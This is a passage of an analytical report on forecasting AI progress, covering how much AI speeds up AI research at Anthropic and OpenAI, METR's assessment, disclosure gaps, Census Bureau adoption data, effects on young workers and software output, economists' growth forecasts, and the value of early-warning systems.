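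In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would pass fewer than three of five tests in 2029. The tests were to understand a film, understand a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Only the cooking test requires a body, so AI could pass three tests without meeting LeCun's objection. The clearest evidence against LeCun would be a language-model system that learns an unfamiliar physical job with about as much practice as a person needs.

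## How much is AI speeding up AI research, and who can see it?

Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder ranges from autumn 2027 to spring 2030, depending on how much AI already speeds up coding at AI companies. Nobody has measured this speedup well. Simpler forecasts depend on it too, because a trend line assumes that progress continues at its past pace, and AI that helps with AI research can change that pace. Suppose a capability is four years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles and then holds steady, the capability arrives in two years. If the pace doubles and then keeps rising steadily, doubling every year, the capability arrives in about 15 months.

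Sarma and colleagues therefore regard AI's effect on AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. People often call this feedback "recursive self-improvement", but METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, and others only for fully autonomous growth. Hardly anyone denies that some feedback exists, so the disagreement that matters for forecasts is about how strong it is.

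### When the feedback sustains itself

In the simple model of research from the last section, algorithmic efficiency $S$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

where $R$ is research effort and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Better AI can supply some of that effort. Suppose each doubling of $S$ makes AI good enough to multiply research effort by $2^k$. The growth rate is then proportional to $S^{k-\beta}$, which rises as $S$ rises if

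$$k > \beta$$

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version of this condition. The paper calls the result a "self-sustaining acceleration" because progress would keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stopped growing.

Weaker feedback still speeds up research. If people and chips add to research effort at a steady rate $g$, efficiency eventually grows at the rate $g/(\beta - k)$. With $\beta$ at 1 and $k$ at 0.5, that is twice as fast as it would grow without AI's help. A company's research could therefore be going twice as fast because of AI even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

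### What could break it

Ideas may get harder to find once AI has found the easy ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. Two tests are consistent with this. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. METR gave six AI models code that people had already improved over 77 rounds of a public contest. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions, with up to $10,000 to spend.

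Some gains also have a limit. If two training processes each use half of the computing power, making one of them infinitely efficient only halves the total.

Scarce computing power could weaken the feedback by lowering $k$. Most ideas need experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. If AI generates ten times as many ideas while the world's supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, many will have to wait to be tested. Choosing experiments better could make up for some of the shortage, but Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to estimate how far labour can replace experiments, and it was inconclusive. Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs, so AI could discover them faster than companies could use them.

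Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research could be narrow, so a forecast of automated AI research is not by itself a forecast of AGI. AI might keep getting better at optimising code and solving problems with checkable answers but improve little at other work, and those narrow gains could be enough to keep the acceleration going.

### Is the feedback strong enough already?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the feedback sustains itself if a 4.5-point improvement in AI doubles research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

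Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers, but Anthropic's staff have since estimated that it quadruples their output. If they are right, output rose by 9% per point, or about 48% for every 4.5 points. Because the staff probably overestimated the gain, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

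The conclusion depends heavily on $\beta$, which companies could estimate much better than outsiders can. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, $\beta$ falls to 0.48, and an extra 4.5 points need to raise research effort by only 39%. A fourfold gain in output would then be enough, but a twofold gain, which comes to 22% for every 4.5 points, would not.

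### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This figure counts lines merged to production, while the figure of 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have given also includes scripts and experimental code.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Counting this as four years of research time saved would be wrong, because without Claude the company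 would probably have left most of the errors alone.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. It uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

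Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't check whether the models rate their own contribution accurately. Even if they do, a 26% share of the work doesn't translate directly into a speedup. If that work took people no time and AI didn't help with the rest, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much ($1/0.74$).

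Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink long timelines if AI "substantially" automates more than half of AI research. Planners can't use a trigger like this until it specifies a level of automation. On Anthropic's index, the company has already passed the threshold if AL3 counts as substantial, but is about halfway there if only AL4 does.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the company defines the intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate, and OpenAI itself judged that it had met the goal.

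In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This count is a closer measure of research output, but agents may make it easy to run experiments that weren't worth running before. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

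Researchers can hand far more work to agents and still have to check nearly all of it. Heavier use of agents is therefore compatible with Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents have become dependable much more slowly than METR's trend suggests.

Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude could often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but following it every time would have replaced many good decisions with worse ones.

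### How much faster people work

Most estimates of AI's effect on workers come from asking them. METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to doubt their answers. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%, so their estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5 ($1.19/0.80$).

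The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers used the tools of early 2025. A follow-up by METR (2026) suggested that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but METR couldn't say reliably by how much. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they held back tasks on which they expected it to help a lot. The remaining tasks probably make AI look less useful than it is. Randomised trials may get harder to run as AI improves.

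Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) asked technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. A worker who uses AI to finish ten minor tasks that weren't worth doing before works much faster but doesn't produce much more value. METR thinks value is closer to what a forecaster of AI research needs, although respondents find it harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues put the self-reported gains in this survey at 1.4 to 2 times.

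Anthropic's figures are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra tasks. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's trial, the gain would be about 2.7 times, but we have no particular reason to expect the two errors to match.

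Staff surveys have influenced decisions about risk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support the conclusion, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

By October, Anthropic's staff claimed an average gain of about 12 times in informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into them, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

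### How much faster AI is improving

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the best available attempt to measure the pace of progress itself. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

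Analysts could reasonably get other answers from the same data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress since then look like an acceleration. The index also mostly covers tasks with checkable answers.

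METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The 12-fold gain that employees claimed is much larger, but it may be compatible with this estimate. Kwa's model gives labour an exponent of 0.2, so a 12-fold increase in labour raises output only by a factor of $12^{0.2} \approx 1.6$. The agreement may be a coincidence, since both inputs are rough.

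Lorica also reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, algorithms and data must have improved much more than 1.9 times as fast, because compute has contributed at its old rate. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, efficiency would have to improve about three times as fast as before under Epoch AI's growth rates from the last section, or about 2.4 times as fast under METR's. An error in the estimated pace therefore produces an even larger error in the estimated effect on algorithms.

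Anthropic had described the effect more cautiously in its public risk report in August, which said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate of just under two. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

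A forecaster would hardly distinguish between 1.97 and 2, but the difference can matter when a company's safety commitments depend on a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording wasn't false as a central estimate, but it omitted the company's uncertainty about the estimate and how close it was to the threshold.

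Published estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research rose quickly during the autumn. Zvi lists at least 1.5 times from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, about 1.7 times from the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and then 1.9 times from METR. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, so the rise doesn't mean that progress sped up that much within six weeks.

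METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### What companies know and outsiders don't

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would most reduce uncertainty about feedback. AI companies already have much of this data or could collect it.

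| Data | What it would help estimate | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain estimates for models since 2024 |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI agents | Growth in research effort, and which input is scarce | Rough estimates for staff and experiments, almost nothing for agents |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to progress | Benchmarks, surveys and selected examples |
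| Progress by teams given different amounts of labour and computing power | Whether extra AI labour can replace experiments | Inconclusive studies |

The last row requires an expensive experiment. A cheaper alternative would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would have the usual problems of self-reports, but they would at least be estimates of the right quantity.

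Companies voluntarily publish some figures of this kind. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. OpenAI announced that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but we can't tell from the growth what the share is now, which would have been more useful to know.

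In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for removing so much of the evidence from METR's published assessment. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

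The second reason is a serious one for withholding details of research methods. It applies less obviously to totals, such as the share of spending that goes to agents, although a rival could use even these to decide where to invest. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may fear regulators or damage to their reputation, and that no company wants to be the only one to disclose such data. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could give it reasons both to emphasise fast progress and to play down danger.

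METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different estimate.

### What laws and outside evaluators would reveal

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most management of AI risks was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law. These laws mainly concern safety. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incidents. A forecaster could learn from these disclosures that a company considers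 automated research a risk, but neither law requires it to publish how much AI speeds up its research.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering one item in the table. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used in training and give the figure to regulators on request. Regulators could use the figure to estimate algorithmic efficiency, but developers don't have to publish it.

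Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures might never need to ask how fast the company's research is going.

Embedded evaluators could learn much more. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in people from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its employees have. These evaluators could follow experiments as they happen, including failed ones, and compare staff's claims with records of what AI did. They could also notice a change in the pace of research months before the public could see it in a new model.

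How much forecasters learn from embedded evaluators will depend on what those evaluators are allowed to publish. METR had unusual access, but the public received mostly its conclusions. If embedded evaluators work under similar terms, forecasters will get better-informed opinions and more frequent updates, but they still won't have the underlying numbers to use in their own models. Evaluators at a single company also can't show whether its rivals are speeding up by the same amount.

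## How soon do new capabilities change work and the economy?

Even with complete data from inside AI companies, forecasters couldn't tell when AI will change the work of hospitals, law firms and factories, because a capability can exist for years before it has much effect.

Suppose a system can read medical scans as well as a radiologist. A hospital has to pay for it and connect it to patient records. The hospital also has to change who does what, because reading a scan in a second saves little time if the patient still waits a month for an appointment. Building another scanner still takes as long as it did before. A regulator has to approve the system, and someone has to accept liability for its mistakes.

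Regulation probably affects what AI does in a hospital more than whether the hospital uses it. Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index, said at the event recorded in Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026) that many studies of clinical AI don't use real patient data, which regulators may well want to see. Yet the consultancy Kent Applied, in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), finds from Census Bureau data that 27.6% of American health and social care businesses used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. Much of this use may be for paperwork, such as automatic notes of appointments.

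### The cases for slow and fast spread

Electricity is the usual example of slow spread. American factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The big productivity gains came decades later, only after owners gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, and argue that adoption is limited by how quickly people and institutions change, however fast the methods improve. On this view, by now many people should have tried AI, few firms should have reorganised around it, and its effect on national statistics should be very small.

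AI could spread quickly because it runs on computers and networks that firms already have. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted it faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using the leading systems every week. But people can use a chatbot every week without any reorganisation of their work.

A stronger argument is that capable AI could help companies adopt it, for example by writing the software that connects it to their records or by training their staff. The cost of adoption would then fall as AI improves. If this were already happening on a large scale, we would expect adoption to be speeding up, firms to be using AI for more of their work, and small firms without technical staff to be catching up with large ones.

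### A survey question that changed twice

The best-known American measure of AI adoption comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. It used to ask whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which also covers marketing, accounting and administration. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%. By the end of the year, it was about 18%.

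Someone who saw only the numbers would conclude that adoption had nearly doubled within a few months. The change in wording also distorts later comparisons. With the new wording throughout, the rate grew 42% in just under 11 months, from 17.3% to 24.6%. Comparing the October 2026 rate of 24.6% with the 10% measured under the old wording in autumn 2025 would suggest growth of about 150% in a year.

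Nobody can reliably convert the old figures into new ones. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed calculates that the same ratio would have put the American rate at about 45% in October 2025, but the Census Bureau found 17% a month later.

The old question also misled people in the other direction, with several early papers citing its low rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) recalls a September 2025 chart that appeared to show AI use at large companies starting to fall, from about 14% to 12%. Under the new wording, the rate for companies with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

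The Census Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026. To comply with an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first results, while "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and "no" from 65.8% to 61.9%. Nobody has established that the new name caused this. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so whether measured AI use rose or fell depends on whether analysts include the "do not know" answers in the total.

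New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate. Over the eleven months with consistent wording, that ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.33 for AI, or about 65% a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, half of American firms will use AI around the end of 2028 and nine in ten by the middle of 2033. This would be much faster than electrification. But the ratio grew by about 75% in the last year of the old question, so adoption doesn't seem to have sped up as AI improved.

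### Wide use, shallow use

Other surveys give very different levels of AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's figure with one survey of individuals and one of senior executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) weights firms' answers to the Census Bureau by their number of employees.

| Survey, around the end of 2025 | What the figure counts | Result |
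|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers at firms that use AI | 32% |
| Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Senior executives | Workers at firms that use AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the gaps come mostly from whom each survey samples and whether it counts firms or workers, since large firms employ most people and use AI most. Judging by the weighted Census figure, firm size explains less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. The rest presumably comes from question wording, who answers, and which firms take part. Some executives may also feel pressure to report that they use AI.

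The second and third rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. More workers say they use AI at work than are employed by firms that report using it. Either many workers use AI without the person who fills in their firm's Census Bureau form knowing, or that person doesn't count occasional use.

Most of this use is light. Only 12% of workers in the survey of individuals had used generative AI every day of the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their productivity during those hours, it would add less than 4% to their output in a 40-hour week.

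The results are similar for smaller firms. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had been through its training programme and found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). People who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on new technology than most owners, so the 18% figure is more informative than the 86% figure.

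There is little sign yet that AI is helping firms adopt it. In October 2026, 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 in firms with at least 20 employees, but didn't change significantly in smaller ones. Comparing adoption rates by firm size is a weak test, because a large firm can answer "yes" if a single department uses AI. A better test would compare how much of each firm's work AI does.

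### More code, slightly more software

Programmers have used AI more intensively than almost anyone else, so their output may show the effects of deeper use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three types of tool they studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

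| Measure | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3-fold |

A forecaster who measured productivity by commits would report a gain of 180%, six times the 30% gain in software releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

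A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let $A$ be the amount of code and $H$ the amount of human work that follows, both equal to 1 before AI. If the two matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of

$$Y = \left(\frac{A^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

With 2.8 times as much code and the same human work, output rises by 24%, and even infinitely more code would raise it by only 26%. An AI that was even better at writing code would therefore add little to output, but one that could take over reviewing might raise it a lot. This is one reason economic effects can arrive suddenly after better AI has seemed to change very little for a long time.

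Releases are an imperfect measure of output too. A developer may put more into each release, or release on a fixed schedule however much is ready. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest benefits could be. But the app store results are even less encouraging than the release data. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, with the sharpest rise in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces studied. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people need longer to find the good ones.

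### Young workers

The most discussed evidence of an effect on jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

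Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the headline figure. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs have disappeared. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

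As with the Census Bureau's figures, a change of method can look like a trend. By the simpler measure the paper now uses, the gap grew from 15% to 19%. Earlier versions reported declines of 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to each firm. Comparing the 13% with the current 19% would overstate the growth over the year.

Rising interest rates are one rival explanation, because they hit technology firms and other employers of young graduates at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Another is that some companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for exposure to interest rates and for remote work. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where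 people use AI to replace tasks, a pattern that neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce.

Other results fit the AI explanation less well. The gap shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires. More exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Young workers' employment began to fall behind at the start of 2023, but *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI in production. Even allowing for the narrow survey question, AI was very unlikely to have been doing enough work to explain the first months of the decline. AI is a more plausible cause of the gap's widening since 2025.

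AI could also reduce hiring without doing any of the work. In the discussion at Brookings, the AI Index's co-chair Ray Perrault mentioned that some companies would rather spend their money on hardware and data centres than on people. In that case, hiring might recover if investment in AI fell, whereas jobs that AI had taken over probably wouldn't come back.

Two studies from 2025 found no comparable effect. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but using the records, the researchers ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1% or 2%. In the United States, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab compared the occupations of recent graduates with those of slightly older graduates and found that the difference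 had changed little since ChatGPT's release.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Danish data ended in 2024, before agents could do much, and an average over workers of all ages could hide a fall in hiring of young workers. The Yale comparison relied on a national household survey, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider too small to measure young workers in exposed jobs precisely. So the null results are good evidence against large effects on the whole workforce before 2025, which the ADP data don't show either, but weaker evidence against an effect on young workers in 2026.

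Employers report that AI has had little effect on employment. In a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of responding firms said AI had increased their total employment, 2.0% said it had decreased it and 95.7% reported no change. Results were almost the same two years earlier. However, these figures count firms rather than workers, so a hundred small businesses with no change outweigh one large employer that has stopped hiring graduates.

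### What economists forecast

Economists' forecasts of AI's effects range from a barely visible improvement to growth without precedent. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, published in 2025, is among the lowest. He multiplied the share of work exposed to AI (20%), the share of that work that would be worth automating within ten years (23%) and the resulting cost saving (14.4%):

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

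That is a productivity gain of about 0.7% over a decade. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, so it may be a poor guide to language models. In the same year, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035.

Business leaders expect faster change. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Nine in ten of the executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years, so their forecast depends on AI having a larger effect than it has had so far.

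Epoch AI's GATE model allows much larger effects. Each year, the simulated economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary investment, and chips and research for AI. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, and the chips then work as additional labour on those tasks. The extra output pays for more chips, which can push growth above 10% a year. Tasks that still need people limit output, much as human review does in software.

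In GATE's basic form, firms can use AI for a task as soon as there is enough effective compute to automate it. The model therefore leaves out most of the delays described in this section, although Epoch AI added optional settings for some of them. In the model, investors also spend far more on AI from the outset than they do in reality. Its results are best read as what could happen if AI became able to do nearly all work and nothing slowed adoption.

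Acemoglu's estimate differs from GATE's mainly because they make different assumptions about which tasks AI will be able to do, and whether AI can add to the workforce or only make existing tasks cheaper. The speed of adoption explains less of the difference. If firms automated all of the exposed work in Acemoglu's calculation, instead of 23% of it, the gain would still be only 2.9%. A faster adoption rate therefore wouldn't make his calculation suitable for a forecaster who expects AGI by 2035, because it assumes a much weaker technology.

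### Slow adoption or delayed effects?

The small effects so far have two main explanations, which imply different forecasts. Firms may hardly be using AI, in which case effects will come when they use it more. Or some firms may already use it heavily but need time to reorganise before the gains appear. If so, part of the effect would arrive even if AI stopped improving.

Yes-or-no questions about adoption can't distinguish between these explanations. Sharat Raghavan, LinkedIn's head of economic research, said at the Brookings event that there is a lot of data on exposure, skills and adoption, but that AI's ability to do a task doesn't show that using it is more productive. The most useful missing data would follow the same firms for several years and record how much of their work AI does, when they changed jobs and procedures to suit AI, and how their output and hiring changed afterwards.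 AI companies could supply part of this from their records of each customer's usage.

If effects are delayed, firms that reorganised in 2024 should now be pulling ahead of firms that use AI just as much but reorganised in 2026. If low adoption is the obstacle, heavy users should already be doing better, whenever they started, but there should be few of them. If firms that have reorganised and used AI heavily for years still gain little, that would suggest the capability is worth less in practice than test scores imply.

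Well-run firms may adopt AI first and would have grown faster anyway, so comparing adopters with other firms isn't enough to show AI's effect. A company with many branches could avoid this problem by introducing AI to them in random order. The Census Bureau could also correct its series by asking a random half of its sample the old questions and the other half the new ones for a few months, which would show how much of each jump came from the wording.

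## Which investments would improve the evidence most?

Asking half of the Census Bureau's sample the old question would take a few months and cost little. Filling most other gaps in the evidence on AI progress would take more money or more cooperation from AI companies. Sarma and colleagues propose that American agencies, foundations, universities and AI companies make five investments: adversarial reviews of influential forecasting models, forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, continuous independent testing, models of how AI spreads through the economy, and systems that monitor leading indicators.

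They don't rank the five, and they add that most of this work won't matter under the shortest timelines. A funder with a limited budget therefore has to work out what each kind of evidence is worth and how soon it would arrive.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a government faces an 8% chance of losing $100 billion and can avert the loss by spending $10 billion on preparations. Preparing costs $10 billion and not preparing costs $8 billion on average (0.08 × $100 billion), so without more information the government does best not to prepare.

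Now suppose a monitoring system gives a warning in 80% of the cases where the loss is coming, and a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it isn't. The chance of a warning is

$$0.08 \times 0.8 + 0.92 \times 0.1 = 0.156$$

If the government prepares only after a warning, it spends 1.56 on average. The cases the system misses cost another 1.6 (0.08 × 0.2 × 100), for a total of about 3.2. The system is therefore worth up to 4.8, even though 59% of its warnings are false.

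A warning that comes too late to act on has no value. If half of the correct warnings come too late and the government can't tell which, the total rises to 6.4 and the system's value falls from 4.8 to 1.6. If fewer than about a quarter come in time, the government would do better to ignore the system. Catching 90% of cases instead of 80% would add only 0.7 to the system's value, so in this example speed matters much more than accuracy.

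The warning also has to change a decision. Here the chance of the loss is 8% before the forecast, 41% after a warning and 1.9% if no warning comes. The warning therefore matters only for preparations that cost between 1.9% and 41% of the loss, since cheaper ones are worthwhile either way and more expensive ones never are.

People with very different starting beliefs will therefore value the same system differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up study, the sceptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the worried group ended with 20%. If we use those numbers in the example, a warning would raise the sceptics' estimate only to about 1%, which is too low to justify spending 10. They would act on a warning only if the false-alarm rate were below 1%. The worried group would prepare even without the system, but it would still be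 worth 3.6 to them because it would often spare them the expense of preparing.

### Comparing the models

The review of forecasting models is probably the cheapest of the five proposals. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to rebuild models such as Biological Anchors, vary the assumptions, develop alternatives with different structures, and list in one place the values each model uses. Universities could do this with grants from the National Science Foundation or from IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency.

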